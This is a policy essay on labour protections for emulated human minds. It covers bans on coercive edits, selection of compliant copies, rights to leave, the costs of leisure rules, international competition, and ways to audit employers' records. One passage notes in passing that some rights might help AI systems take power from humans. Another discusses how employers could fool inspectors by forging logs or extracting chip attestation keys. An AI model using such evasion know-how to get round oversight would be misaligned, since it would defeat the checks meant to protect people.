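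The licence also protects the original better than it protects the people users make from him. If a user builds a new mind from the brain scans and it still counts as a LoadBear, the terms apply to it. Otherwise it is a derivative work, and the user needs a LoadBear's permission to handle it. So a mind altered beyond recognition would become somebody else's copyrighted material. A labour law should protect that mind because it can suffer and object, no matter how little it resembles the original.

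LoadBear's remedy for a breach is to consider himself free and look for another server. That depends on his noticing the breach and minding it, and a successful coercive edit could prevent both. His terms for contacting the outside world are meant to help, but an edited worker may have no wish to complain. His policy of keeping the original saved state, without any improvements, is more useful. He reasons that it will always be possible to train a LoadBear but not to undo the training. Requiring employers to keep each worker's unedited state would preserve evidence of what the worker used to want and a way to restore it.

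### Selecting copies instead of editing them

Even a perfect ban on editing would let an employer get compliant workers by choosing among copies. Suppose the employer starts 1,000 copies of the translator, gives each a different month of ordinary experience and then measures how readily each accepts extra work. If their compliance follows a bell curve, the most compliant copy can be expected to score about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. (A standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread.) The employer can then save that copy's state and make all its future workers from it, without editing anyone.

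The gain depends on how many copies the employer tests and on how much of the difference between them lasts. If half of the variance in scores comes from lasting differences and the rest from mood or luck, the gain in lasting compliance is half as large.

| Copies tested | Expected gain if all differences last | Expected gain if half the variance lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations | 0.8 |
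| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

A large number of standard deviations may still be a small change, because copies start identical and a month's experience may not make them very different. If the average copy accepts two hours of unpaid overtime a week and the standard deviation is half an hour, the best of 1,000 accepts about 3.6 hours, assuming all differences last. But the employer can then start 1,000 copies of the winner, let them diverge for another month and select again. If the spread stayed the same, ten rounds would bring the figure to about 18 hours. The spread would probably change. It could shrink if the employer ran out of copies who could accept more, or widen if the employer gave copies very different experiences. Hanson expects members of a large copy family to try hard to differ from one another, even in their values, which would also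 give the employer more variation to select from.

Testing costs a large employer little. Testing 1,000 copies for a month uses 83 subjective years of computing. If the employer then ran 100,000 copies of the winner for a year each, one round of testing would add less than a tenth of a per cent to its computing bill.

Selection also produces workers who can honestly say that their opinions are their own. OpenMind gives Emma her values partly by trying different learning histories until it finds one that works, and she holds those values deeply and experiences them as authentic. Every step in the chosen history may seem like ordinary life to the worker. The employer manipulates the worker by choosing among histories, most of which ended in deletion.

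MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, fear that owners will shape AI systems to prefer servitude and to be as productive as possible, and compare the result to factory-farmed chickens. Broiler chickens now grow about four times as fast as they did in the 1950s, largely because of selective breeding. Bostrom and Shulman think that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. They also think consent may not be enough, partly because an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into a huge exploited underclass if there were market demand for compliance.

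The law could forbid employers to use certain facts in choosing which copies to multiply, such as whether a copy refused an edit, complained or took the time off she was owed. Labour laws already forbid employers to punish human workers for similar reasons. A ban on all selection would be unworkable, since every employer chooses whom to hire and promote. Even this narrower ban would be hard to enforce, because an employer could select for output, such as pages translated per day, and get copies who skip their breaks.

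Making it expensive to reject copies might work better. Shulman's method depends on freeing the hardware used by copies that fail. Suppose the law entitled each of the 999 unsuccessful translators to ten more subjective years of running time at the employer's expense. In the example above, this would raise the cost of one round of testing from under a tenth of a per cent to about 10 per cent of the employer's computing bill. Storing the copies would not satisfy this requirement, since the employer could otherwise archive them all cheaply. A large employer might still find selection profitable, since it could spread the cost over millions of workers.

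### Leaving for good

Quitting does little to protect a worker if the employer keeps an earlier saved state of her. Suppose the translator resigns on Wednesday and moves to hardware of her own. The employer can start another copy from Monday's state, before she had decided to resign, and get two more days of work. It can then do the same again. In a paper on rapid AI progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose considering a right for digital people to leave certain conditions permanently, which would include a ban on reloading copies who had objected to being reloaded.

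It is hard to decide which saved states the ban should cover. If it covered only the state in which the translator resigned, the employer would keep using the one saved on Monday. If it covered every state she had passed through, one resignation could end the use of a state from which the employer had started 999 other copies, all of them content. Employers would then avoid lineages in which any copy seemed likely to resign, which would again favour compliant workers.

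A workable compromise would give the translator control over every state saved since she separated from her sister copies, because those states contain nobody else. The employer could keep using the shared state, but would have to tell each new copy, before she began work, how many earlier copies had resigned and why. She could then leave at once on the same terms. If more than, say, one in ten left, the employer would have to retire the state. A worker who never had sister copies would control all the states saved since her employment began, so the employer in the Wednesday example could not start her again.

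MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention giving digital people the option to be switched off. Some workers would want that only if they knew nobody could restart them, so the right to leave should include deleting the saved states they control. Current workers should also be able to give instructions about their saved states, because a stored copy cannot object.

Besides a right to leave, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest minimum standards for the digital minds that people may create. A sentient mind would have to be able to express its interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons and say that it wanted to leave its circumstances. These standards would apply whether the employer had edited, trained or selected the mind. They do not solve the problem of a worker who could refuse but never does. MacAskill and Moorhouse also do not want to grant as many rights as possible, since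 some might make it easier for AI systems to take power from humans. Bostrom and Shulman offer their propositions tentatively and think it is too early to call for government regulation.

With those reservations, the clause on editing might read:

1. Nobody may change a worker's mind, or a saved state, except by running her normally, unless she has agreed beforehand. A reset is a change.
2. Her agreement counts only if refusing would not cost her job, speed or running time, and if the employer has told her how earlier copies answered and what the change did to them.
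3. A change that mainly benefits the employer also needs approval from an independent guardian and from a copy started from her last unedited state, who has seen its effects.
4. A guardian alone may approve an urgent repair. A worker may have any edit reversed, and the employer must keep the unedited state for that purpose.
5. An employer may not choose which copies to multiply because of refusals, complaints or time off, and must pay for a fixed period of running time for every copy it tests and rejects.
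6. A worker who leaves may forbid anybody to start her again from any state saved since she separated from her sister copies.

The fifth clause would probably be the easiest to evade, because an employer need not record why it preferred one copy to another. Compulsory limits on hours would remove part of the motive for evading it. If no translator may work more than 48 hours a week, an employer gains nothing extra from a copy who would gladly work 80, so it has less reason to search for her among 1,000 others. The employer would still gain from copies who never complained, because they would not report violations of the limit.

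## What the standard costs and whether it survives competition

Emulated workers use computing during the hours off that the standard gives them, and somebody has to pay for it. If the cost is high, employers have a reason to hide workers from inspectors, and a country that enforces the standard is at a disadvantage against rivals that do not.

### The price of an hour's work

Suppose that each subjective hour costs c to run, whether the worker spends it at her desk, on a walk or asleep. If she works w hours in every 24, each hour of work costs 24c/w. That comes to 1.5c for a 16-hour day, 2c for a 12-hour day and 3c for an 8-hour day. A copy who starts from a peak state and ends after the task costs close to c per hour of work. In the io9 interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson makes the same comparison for an eight-hour shift. A copy who ends after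 the shift costs a third as much per hour of work as one who then rests for 16 hours.

The same arithmetic gives a price for each of the rules drafted earlier.

| Arrangement | Cost of one hour's work |
|---|---|
| Peak-state copies with no time off | Just over c |
| Short-lived copies who earn half an hour off per hour worked | 1.5c |
| Short-lived copies who earn 80 minutes off per hour worked | 2.3c |
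| Long-lived worker, 12 hours a day, seven days a week | 2c |
| Long-lived worker, 48-hour week | 3.5c |

The draft has a flaw, because an employer who obeyed every clause would still have a reason to switch to short-lived copies. A long-lived worker on a 48-hour week costs more than twice as much per hour as a short-lived copy who gets her half hour off. The 80-minute ratio narrows the difference but doesn't close it, because a copy who lives for a few hours never needs to sleep.

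These figures are in hours, but employers care about output. If emulated workers tired as the munitions workers did, a long-lived worker would produce only about 12 per cent more in an 84-hour week than in a 48-hour one, for the same running cost. The weekly limit would then cost her employer little. An employer who relies on copies who always start fresh would bear the full cost of any time off. Those employers would probably put up most of the resistance to the standard.

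The draft also lets a copy go on running at "a modest speed" after her time off, and this could be its most expensive clause. At human speed she would use about 730 subjective hours of computing a month. If investments doubled every month, a fund of 730c could pay for this indefinitely, since each month's growth would cover that month's bill. But if she had worked for eight hours and earned four hours off, the fund would raise the cost of her work from 1.5c an hour to about 93c. At one thousandth of human speed, the fund would be only 0.73c and her work would cost about 1.6c an hour. These figures depend on very high returns. At 5 per cent a year, even a retirement at one thousandth of human speed would need a fund of about 175c, which would raise the cost of her work to 23c an hour. Hanson lists low interest rates, along with revolutions and wars, as the main obstacles to an indefinite retirement.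 The clause should therefore name a speed, and for copies who do short jobs it would have to be close to one thousandth of human speed.

### What an employer saves by hiding workers

In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that rules which raise the price of emulated labour encourage slavery. He quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who wrote in 2006 about Russian serfdom that enslaving a man is profitable only when a free man's wage is well above the cost of feeding, housing and clothing him. In Krugman's account, Europe was so crowded by 1300 that wages were close to that cost, and serfdom had withered away. In the sixteenth century, gunpowder made the steppe nomads less dangerous and opened rich land to Russian settlers. Labour became scarce, wages threatened to rise, and landowners tied the peasants to the land.

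Hanson supposes that an emulation costs $10 a year and that the market wage is $100. Many people would then be tempted to copy workers against their will onto secret computers and torture them to make them work. Finding the victims might require continual inspection of every object that could house a computer. He thinks letting wages fall to near subsistence is more robust, because hidden slaves would then save their owners very little money.

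A leisure rule gives employers much less reason to cheat than a $100 wage does. Suppose the rule raises the cost of a year's labour from $10 to $20. Hiding a worker and giving her no time off then saves an employer $10 a year, while evading the $100 wage saves $90. If inspectors catch one hidden worker in 20, the fine has to be 20 times the saving to cancel the average gain from cheating.

| | Leisure rule | $100 wage |
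|---|---|---|
| Legal cost of a year's labour | $20 | $100 |
| Saving from hiding the worker | $10 | $90 |
| Fine needed at a 5 per cent chance of detection | $200 | $1,800 |
| Chance of detection needed if the fine cannot exceed $50 | 20 per cent | No chance is high enough |

The last row matters because a fine works only if the employer can pay it. A small company with 10,000 hidden workers would owe $2 million under the leisure rule and $18 million under the wage rule, and it might own nothing but its computers. If a court could collect no more than $50 per worker, the company would save money by evading the $100 wage even if detection were certain. Complying with the leisure rule would still be worthwhile if inspectors caught one hidden worker in five. A stricter leisure rule needs a larger fine. If a 48-hour week raised the cost from $10 to $35, the saving from evasion would be $25 and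 the fine at 5 per cent would be $500.

The calculation assumes that the year of labour and the chance of detection cover the same period. Suppose instead that an inspector has a 5 per cent chance of finding the machine in any clock year. A hidden worker running at 1,000 times human speed does 1,000 subjective years of work in that time and saves her employer $10,000, so the fine has to be $200,000. The law should therefore set the fine per subjective hour. If the employer has no records, a court could presume that the machine ran at full speed from the day the employer bought it.

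Hanson gave a similar example in a published 2006 email debate with the bioethicist James Hughes, who had criticised *If Uploads Come First* in his book *Citizen Cyborg*. They consider an upload called John Smith who wants to start a business with 10,000 employees. Hardware costs $1 a year per worker and the legal wage is $100. If Smith follows the law, he pays $1 million a year. If he secretly runs 10,000 copies of himself, he pays $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies will presumably not complain. If the law instead required only enough leisure to double the hardware cost, Smith would pay $20,000 legally and save $10,000 by cheating, before the cost of hiding the computers. If hiding them cost $50,000 a year, he would do it to avoid the wage but not to avoid the leisure requirement.

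In the same debate, Hanson said he found it hard to imagine regulation raising upload wages to more than ten times their unregulated level, because the incentive to cheat grows as the legal wage rises further above the market wage. By this estimate, regulators could enforce a standard that multiplies the cost of labour by two or even 3.5.

Hughes replied that employers everywhere evade labour law and that the remedy is a more effective state. He broke the speed limit every day on his way to work in Connecticut and had received two tickets in ten years. Proper enforcement would take about ten times as many police officers, which nobody could afford, but trackers in cars would make it cheap. The public would then have to decide which limit it wanted, and he suspected it would raise the limit to the 80 miles an hour that people already drove. The same could happen to a leisure standard. Human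 employers often break a 48-hour limit slightly and nobody notices. If machines logged every subjective second, the same limit would be much stricter in practice, and a legislature might prefer a looser one that it was willing to enforce exactly.

Letting wages fall, as Hanson proposes, would not remove the need for inspectors. His remedy works if owners use force only to keep the difference between a worker's wage and her upkeep. If threats also made workers produce more, an employer would gain from making threats even at subsistence wages.

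### Long hours as a rat race

The usual argument for an hours limit is that no employer can afford to be generous alone. A stronger argument is that long hours waste effort even from the workers' own point of view. George Akerlof's *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976) describes employers who cannot see directly who the best workers are, so they judge by something visible, such as long hours. The best workers then put in more hours than the work justifies to set themselves apart.

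Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, argue that this happens in large law firms. Partners share the firm's income, so they want to promote associates (junior lawyers) who will keep working hard. They cannot observe that trait, so they judge it by the hours each associate bills to clients. Associates respond by working inefficiently long hours. The evidence comes from two large firms, and the argument depends on partners sharing income, which many employers of emulations would not do.

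Other surveys suggest that many associates would accept less money for shorter hours. In an online poll that the magazine called unscientific, ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches* found that 84.2 per cent of 2,377 respondents would take a pay cut for a lower billing requirement, and 31.9 per cent favoured a reduction of a fifth. WorkLife's *Gen Z lawyers grapple with work-life balance reality* (2024) reported that over half of more than 500 young associates would do the same. A rat race would produce these results, but the lawyers might simply have had no chance to choose a shorter contract.

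An example with invented figures shows how a cap on hours could help everyone. Half of a group of emulated lawyers are keen and worth 100 a day to an employer. The others are worth 70, and the employer cannot tell them apart. Any of them can stay beyond eight hours, but the extra hours produce nothing. Each extra hour causes weariness equivalent to losing 6 in pay for a keen lawyer and 10 for an ordinary one. If the keen lawyers stay three extra hours, the ordinary ones have no reason to imitate them, because the 30 they would gain in pay would be cancelled by 30 in weariness. Employers can then pay each group what it is worth, which leaves the keen lawyers with 82 after subtracting weariness and the ordinary ones with 70. If a cap sent everyone home after eight hours, employers could pay them all the average of 85, and both groups would be better off.

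If the law forbids the extra hours, employers can no longer distinguish the groups, so they pay everybody the average, 85, and both groups are better off. If only a quarter of lawyers are keen, though, the average wage is 77.5, which is good for the ordinary lawyers but less than the keen ones had before. In this example, a cap benefits both groups only if at least 40 per cent of lawyers are keen.

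The argument fails if employers already know each copy's ability. An employer who has tested a few dozen copies, as Caplan imagined, can pay the keen lineage 100 and the ordinary one 70 without asking anyone to stay late. A cap would then remove no wasteful hours, and if the extra hours did produce something, it would only forbid useful work. *Signaling and Optimal Sorting* describes a similar result from research on education. Habermalz (2011) found that signals are unnecessary when employers learn workers' skills very quickly and hardly worthwhile when they learn very slowly. In between, a signal becomes more valuable as employers learn faster.

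When a worker from a familiar lineage does a familiar job, employers are close to the case of instant learning. They would know much less about newly scanned people, or about copies who had lived apart for 30 subjective years and changed in ways a short test would miss. The signalling argument is therefore strongest for senior, long-lived workers and weakest for short-lived copies.

Long hours can also come from contests that do not depend on hidden ability. Kovvali and Masur (2025), in *Labor, Leisure, and Law*, describe a firm with two employees that offers a bonus to whoever works longer and deducts it from the other's pay. Both work longer, neither wins, and they would have done better to agree on short days. An employer could run the same contest between two copies of the same translator. Since the copies have the same ability, only effort would separate them, and they could compete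 harder than strangers do. A cap on hours would help both copies.

Kovvali and Masur give another example, in which workers compete for a limited number of good apartments. Some work longer so they can bid more, others have to do the same to keep up, and the extra earnings go to landlords. Emulations might compete in the same way for hardware near the centre of a large city, since those who run fast can meet naturally only if they are close together. Their longer hours would raise rents without creating more central space. Unlike the race to show ability, this one would continue even if employers knew how able each worker was.

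A limit on hours might also lead workers to compete in other ways. A post at Econlib (2013) argued that if a law made long hours expensive, workers would still want to signal their commitment and would accept other burdens to do so, such as less pleasant working conditions. An emulated worker could accept isolation, agree to an edit or give up her retirement. The other clauses of the standard are meant to limit these burdens, so the hours limit would work better with them than alone.

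### Whether lower pay is a harm

Even without a contest, each new copy lowers the pay of the others. In *Upload Economics*, an email list discussion, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) doubted that uploads would prefer the world their choices produced. Each might prefer a thousand copies earning a million dollars each to a million copies earning a thousand dollars each, yet still agree to make one or two more copies. Together, these choices would produce the million poor copies.

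Hanson (2000), in *Upload Economics*, replied that this is a pecuniary externality, an effect on other people that works only through prices. Somebody who makes a better product also hurts competitors, but buyers gain what the competitors lose, so nothing is wasted overall. In both of Finney's worlds, for example, the copies earn a billion dollars in total, but in the second that money supports a thousand times as many lives and buys customers a thousand times as much work.

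The same reasoning applies to leisure. A lawyer who works through her evenings lowers the pay of other lawyers, but her clients get cheaper advice. If hours are long only because of this ordinary competition, economists who judge by total wealth would see no waste to correct. A drafter who accepts this needs another reason to limit hours, such as evidence of a contest, concern about who gets the gains, or Bostrom's wish to preserve activities that nobody pays for.

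Hanson added that if society allowed uploads, some redistribution would make every creature, upload or not, better off. Finney had asked a slightly different question, whether people would still become rich if uploads had an equal share in politics and welfare, or whether the riches came from value transferred out of the uploads. A possible redistribution gives workers nothing until somebody carries it out. In the meantime, a leisure rule gives them part of the gain directly, as time.

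Workers could not pay for this time out of their own wages. *Book review*, a review of *The Age of Em*, asks whether wages would be 50 per cent above subsistence or 1 per cent. Hanson, evidently the author of a reply below it, guesses that 10 per cent would be typical. A worker who costs 24c a day to run, works 12 hours a day and earns 10 per cent more than her running cost is paid 2.2c an hour. On a 48-hour week at that rate, she would earn about 15c a day. Her hourly pay would have to rise by about 59 per cent to keep her running, so customers would have to bear most of the cost.

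Hanson objected to large wage rises partly because they would prevent most uploads from existing. He thinks creating lives worth living is a moral good, so the loss of these lives counts against the policy, though it need not be decisive. Hughes replied that potential people have no rights and that limits on copying would make sense. He compared such limits to laws that send children to school instead of to the fields, which make children less profitable and so give parents less economic reason to have them.

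The objection is weaker against a leisure rule than against a high wage. The same hardware can run the same number of minds whether they are working or at leisure, so in the short run the rule changes how people spend their lives without reducing their number. It would reduce the population later if lower profits led investors to build less hardware.

Hughes proposed two rules, a limit of 50 working hours a week and a requirement that every upload use at least 30 per cent of its computing for personal, unpaid enrichment. The weekly limit would raise the cost of an hour's work to about 3.4c. The enrichment rule would raise it to about 1.4c for a copy who never sleeps, or 2.7c for one who sleeps eight hours a day if sleep does not count as enrichment. The enrichment rule has an advantage over the weekly limit because it applies equally to a copy who lives for an hour and one who lives for a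 century. It needs the same safeguard as the draft, a requirement that each copy receive her own share.

### A country that adopts the standard alone

Hanson expects emulations to compete across borders as well as between companies. He told io9 that if most human-dominated countries were cautious, the new economy would develop in the few places that quickly allowed emulation-friendly practices, and those places "would soon dominate the world". He thinks the rules most likely to survive are those that give a country an advantage, such as intellectual property laws that encourage innovation, and a leisure standard is probably not among them.

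The speed of growth makes even a small disadvantage serious. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One has no standard, and its economy doubles every month. The other adopts the standard, and its growth rate is 20 per cent lower, so its economy doubles every 1.25 months. After t months, the first economy is 2^(0.2t) times the size of the second.

| Months | Size of the unregulated economy relative to the regulated one |
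|---|---|
| 5 | 2 times |
| 12 | 5.3 times |
| 24 | 28 times |
| 36 | 147 times |

If both economies grew as slowly as a rich country does today, the same proportional difference would hardly matter. At 3 per cent a year against 2.4 per cent, the faster economy would take about 119 years to become twice the size of the slower one.

The example assumes that the 20 per cent loss lasts, that neither country changes its laws, and that growth does not slow for other reasons. It also ignores trade, investment and migration between them. The result also depends on what "20 per cent lower" means. If the regulated economy grew by 80 per cent a month instead of 100, the unregulated economy would be 3.5 times as large as the regulated one after a year, rather than 5.3 times.

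The most important assumption is that time off reduces growth at all. If it only reduced the amount produced by a given economy, the damage would be small. An economy that lost a third of its output once and then kept doubling every month would trail its rival by about 18 days. But if the economy grows by reinvesting its output in hardware and workers, lower output also slows growth. In a common textbook model, with illustrative exponents, output is proportional to K^0.45 × H^0.55, where K is machinery and H is hours of work. Raising the cost of work from c to 1.5c cuts the hours that a given amount of hardware yields by a third. That multiplies output by (2/3)^0.55, or about 0.8, so if a fixed share of output goes into expansion, the growth rate falls by about 20 per cent.

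Shulman suggests that deleting and replacing tired copies might give a one-time increase in output. He expects larger gains from mass experiments on training copies, because those improvements accumulate. If he is right, the clauses on editing and the duty to pay for the lives of rejected copies could slow growth more than evenings off would. A country worried about its rivals might be able to keep the leisure rule but feel pressure to weaken the rule on editing.

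He also describes what might happen if a regulated country fell behind. Other countries might give up their regulations to avoid the same fate, or the unregulated country might spread its values as it grew, including by force. A large enough lead would let it disarm the others. He adds that a society of copies who do not fear deletion could take risks that other people would not. For example, a surprise attack might destroy the enemy but lead to retaliation that killed 90 per cent of the attackers. Ordinary people would consider this a disaster, but the copies could replace their losses with new hardware and might regard them as no worse than a normal day's deletions.

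### Trade conditions and a worldwide rule

Countries that adopted the standard could refuse to trade with those that did not, or tax imports by the labour cost saved by breaking it. For example, a translation that took 100 hours of work at c an hour would carry a tax of 250c if domestic translators on a 48-hour week cost 3.5c an hour. Customs officers would have to know how the foreign workers had lived, but the exporter would have good reason to hide this and the translated file would not show it.

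A trade ban would work only if it slowed the outsiders' growth at least as much as the standard slowed growth in the countries that kept it. This is most likely at the start, when the outsiders are small and need foreign hardware and customers. If the ban did not slow them at all, outsiders with 10 per cent of the world economy would overtake everyone else combined in about 16 months at the growth rates in the earlier example. Starting with 1 per cent, they would need about 33 months. Even a ban that had little effect would therefore leave a year or two, which in a fast economy might be long enough to negotiate something more permanent.

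Hanson thought that a legal wage far above the market level would require governments to prevent "free wage zones", and hence global governance. Hughes, who disagreed with him about almost everything else, agreed with him on this. He recommended Bostrom's 2004 paper as a better response to the problem than his own. Bostrom considers banning the technologies that make a joyless economy possible, but thinks everyone would lose too much by giving up their benefits. He prefers a "singleton", a single authority at the highest level that could discourage the most harmful kinds of competition. It might be a world government, a very powerful AI or a moral code that everyone obeyed. It would not need to do much else, as long as nobody could defy it. Hughes doubted that most people would want to live under a despot or an AI, or trust a shared moral code to stop defectors.

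A leisure treaty would need much less power than a world government, but each member would still have to believe that the others were keeping it. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams of copies from a lineage that each country trusts. Every member would see the same information and could raise the alarm independently. The teams could send only short, public messages, so that no one could smuggle out coded secrets, and their hosts would regularly return them to earlier saved states. A country could then admit foreign inspectors without fearing that they would use what they learned to attack it.

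The inspectors' own working conditions would break the standard, because the regular resets that delete the secrets they learn would also delete their memories of their evenings off. A treaty could let inspectors consent to this in advance and give them time off before each reset, but they would not remember that time. The alternative is to let each inspector keep her memories and live afterwards in a place she cannot send messages from, which protects the secrets but confines her.

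Shulman's method could be used for much more than rest periods. He estimates that a government could run one police copy for every other resident. Those police could enforce a liberal constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". A treaty limited to leisure would need fewer inspectors, but by Hanson's reckoning they might still have to examine every computer that could run a worker almost as efficiently as purpose-built hardware, even in countries that had not signed.

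## Checking the employer's records of running time, speed and edits

An inspector who wants to know whether the translator got her evening off would normally start with her employer's records. To test compliance with the rules drafted so far, the records would have to show:

1. every copy that ran, the saved state she started from, and any time off she inherited with it;
2. when she started, paused and stopped, in both clock time and subjective time, and on which machine;
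3. her speed throughout;
4. which subjective hours she spent working, sleeping and off duty, and when she last talked to somebody the employer does not control;
5. every change to her state other than by ordinary running, including resets and edits to saved states, with her consent or refusal;
6. whether the employer deleted her, stored her or let her retire.

Collecting these records would be easy, because a computer that runs an emulation has to track most of this information anyway. However, the employer owns the computer that writes the records, and human employers with that much control over their paperwork often falsify it.

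### Audits of human workplaces

Clothing brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories, partly to check working hours. A Cornell University team analysed 40,458 of these audits and judged about 45 per cent of them unreliable, according to The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*. The share was more than half in China and India, where 31,652 of the audits took place. The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones, as one would expect if factories were hiding long hours. Companies shared the data under non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders cannot easily check the classification.

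Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) describes how factories deceive auditors. Transparentem, a nonprofit that investigates supply chains, interviewed garment workers in India, Malaysia and Myanmar away from their workplaces. Workers at most of the nearly 20 sites described attempts at deception. In Myanmar, staff at one factory coached workers to say that they never worked on Sundays, and another factory paid workers two to six times the daily minimum wage for answering well. One Indian manufacturer kept two sets of time records, which had misled earlier auditors. It said the second set was a safeguard against faults in its attendance system. The investigators did not choose their sites at random or ask every worker about audits, so the interviews can't establish how common these methods are. Transparentem also cites a 2018 survey in which 40 per cent of 203 auditors reported meeting workers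 who seemed to have been coached.

More thorough interviews can help auditors find problems. After one of Transparentem's investigations, two groups of buyers audited the same site, which had about 1,500 to 2,000 workers. One group interviewed 135 people in four hours and found nothing that needed immediate action. The other interviewed 210 people over two and a half days and found several major problems.

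South China Morning Post's *Bribes, fake factories and forged documents* describes consultants whom factories hire to coach workers and supply a second set of books. Some have software that can produce fake papers for an entire workforce in 90 seconds. An employer of emulations could just as easily generate records of 1,000 weekends that never happened, including conversations and weather, with no inconsistencies between them.

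Auditors may also have a reason not to inspect thoroughly. Human Rights Watch quotes a finding that in nearly half of the cases examined, the brand made the factory pay for its own audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this arrangement for pollution audits, covering 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally choose and pay the auditors who measure their emissions. The average price of an audit, about 24,000 rupees, was less than the estimated cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that auditors often did not take them all.

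The researchers assigned about half of the plants at random to a new system that ran for two years:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

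Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to do this. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also improved, so the gain did not come only from hiring more honest people. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Because the researchers made all four changes together, we cannot tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

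A labour inspectorate for emulated workers could copy the first two changes directly. The repeat visits are harder to copy. An engineer can sample a chimney again ten days later, but an inspector can't go back to measure a worker's evening off last Tuesday, so the inspector needs evidence from that day that the employer could not have altered since.

Most long-distance truck drivers in the United States must use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and automatically records when the truck is moving. MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports that the worst violations of the limits on drivers' hours fell by about 36 per cent soon after the requirement began, and by more than half once the government enforced it strictly. But the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* reports that the devices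 may also have contributed to more crashes, because some drivers sped to cover more miles in their permitted hours. Employers of emulations might similarly respond to exact limits on hours by demanding more work in each hour.

The devices have not ended falsification either. Land Line (2026), a truckers' magazine, reported 58,382 violations for false duty records in the previous year, the second most common driver violation. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that some drivers' records are altered to hide driving time without the mark that the rules require on edited entries. An official quoted by Transport Topics (2026) said that some devices are designed to allow this, and that the supplier often changes the data itself during the inspection. Emulated workers would need logging software whose supplier does not depend on employers for its income.

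### What the technical aids prove

A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. Each entry contains a cryptographic hash of the entry before it, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anybody alters a single character. If the employer later changes the translator's Tuesday evening from "work" to "off duty", the fingerprint of Tuesday's entry no longer matches the one stored in Wednesday's. The employer could hide this by rewriting every later entry too, so somebody outside has to hold a recent fingerprint. The labour inspectorate could collect, date and sign one at fixed intervals. If the log still matches a signed fingerprint, the entries it covers existed by that date and have not changed since.

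The intervals between fingerprints have to be short. At speed 1,000, an employer who sends a fingerprint every clock hour can still rewrite up to 42 subjective days of entries. Limiting this to one subjective hour takes a fingerprint every 3.6 seconds. A single fingerprint can cover the logs of a million workers, so a year of 32-byte fingerprints would fill about 280 megabytes.

But the inspectorate will time-stamp a false entry if the employer writes "off duty" while the translator is at her desk. The employer could also keep two logs, as the Indian manufacturer did with its time records, and send fingerprints only from the more flattering one.

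Remote attestation lets the inspector check which program writes the log. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a signed statement containing that number and a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The number stops the employer from reusing an old reply. If the fingerprint belongs to an approved emulation program, the inspector knows that this program, and not the employer, is recording the hours. The program could also block any edit that lacks the required consents.

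All this assumes that the chip's owner cannot extract its key. Research published in 2025 and 2026 found that the owner often can. Researchers with physical access to a server connected inexpensive equipment between the processor and the memory, and used the traffic they observed to defeat the chip's protections. In some cases they recovered signing keys and forged attestations that a remote checker would accept. Chip manufacturers generally do not promise protection against someone who can open the machine. This may be acceptable to a company that rents computers from a reputable data centre, but an employer who owns the building can open any machine in it. With one stolen key, the employer could run the translator on its own software while signing statements that the approved program was running.

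A law could therefore require emulated workers to run on hardware that their employer neither owns nor chooses. As in the Gujarat experiment, an agency could assign each employer a host at random and pay the host from a central fund. The employer could still try to bribe the host, so other engineers would have to open a random sample of the machines and look for added equipment.

A cryptographic proof can show that a program ran as stated without anyone having to trust the chip. The computer that runs the program also produces a short mathematical proof that the program, given a particular starting state and inputs, reached a particular end state. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and experts believe that forging one is infeasible. For general programs, producing the proof commonly takes tens of thousands of times as much computing as running the program, and sometimes around a million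 times as much, though specialised methods can do better on some kinds of arithmetic.

Inspectors would therefore have to ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen hours. If proving an hour costs 100,000 times as much as running it, one proof for every ten million hours would add 1 per cent to the employer's computing bill. A firm with 1,000 translators at speed 1,000 runs nearly nine billion subjective hours a year, so at that rate it would have to prove about 880 of them.

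However, the check could harm the worker. Unless the employer had stored every step of the computation, it would have to run the chosen hour again to produce the proof. If she suffered during that hour, she might suffer through it again. Philosophers disagree about whether an identical second run adds a second experience, but a law meant to prevent suffering should not depend on the answer. Asking for proofs of single seconds instead of hours would shorten any repeated suffering and allow 3,600 times as many checks for the same money.

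| Aid | What it can show | What the employer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has changed an entry since a fingerprint left the building | Write a false entry in the first place |
| Outside time stamp | An entry existed by a certain time | Keep a second log and never send its fingerprints |
| Remote attestation | A genuine chip loaded the approved program, if its key is still secret | Steal the key, or use another machine |
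| Proof of computation | The program led from one recorded state to another | Run the same worker again elsewhere |

### Copies missing from the records

Even if all four aids worked perfectly, they could show only that the runs the employer recorded were genuine, so they could not rule out unrecorded copies. Suppose the employer copies the translator's saved state to an unlisted computer and makes that copy work without rest. The log from the approved machine would still have valid time stamps, genuine attestations and correct proofs. An inspector would find no errors in it, because everything it records is true.

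The approved program could make this harder by encrypting saved states with a key that only approved chips hold, so that a stolen file couldn't be run on other chips. But an employer who could extract a signing key might extract this one too. An employer could also obtain an unencrypted scan made before the law took effect or in a country without the law.

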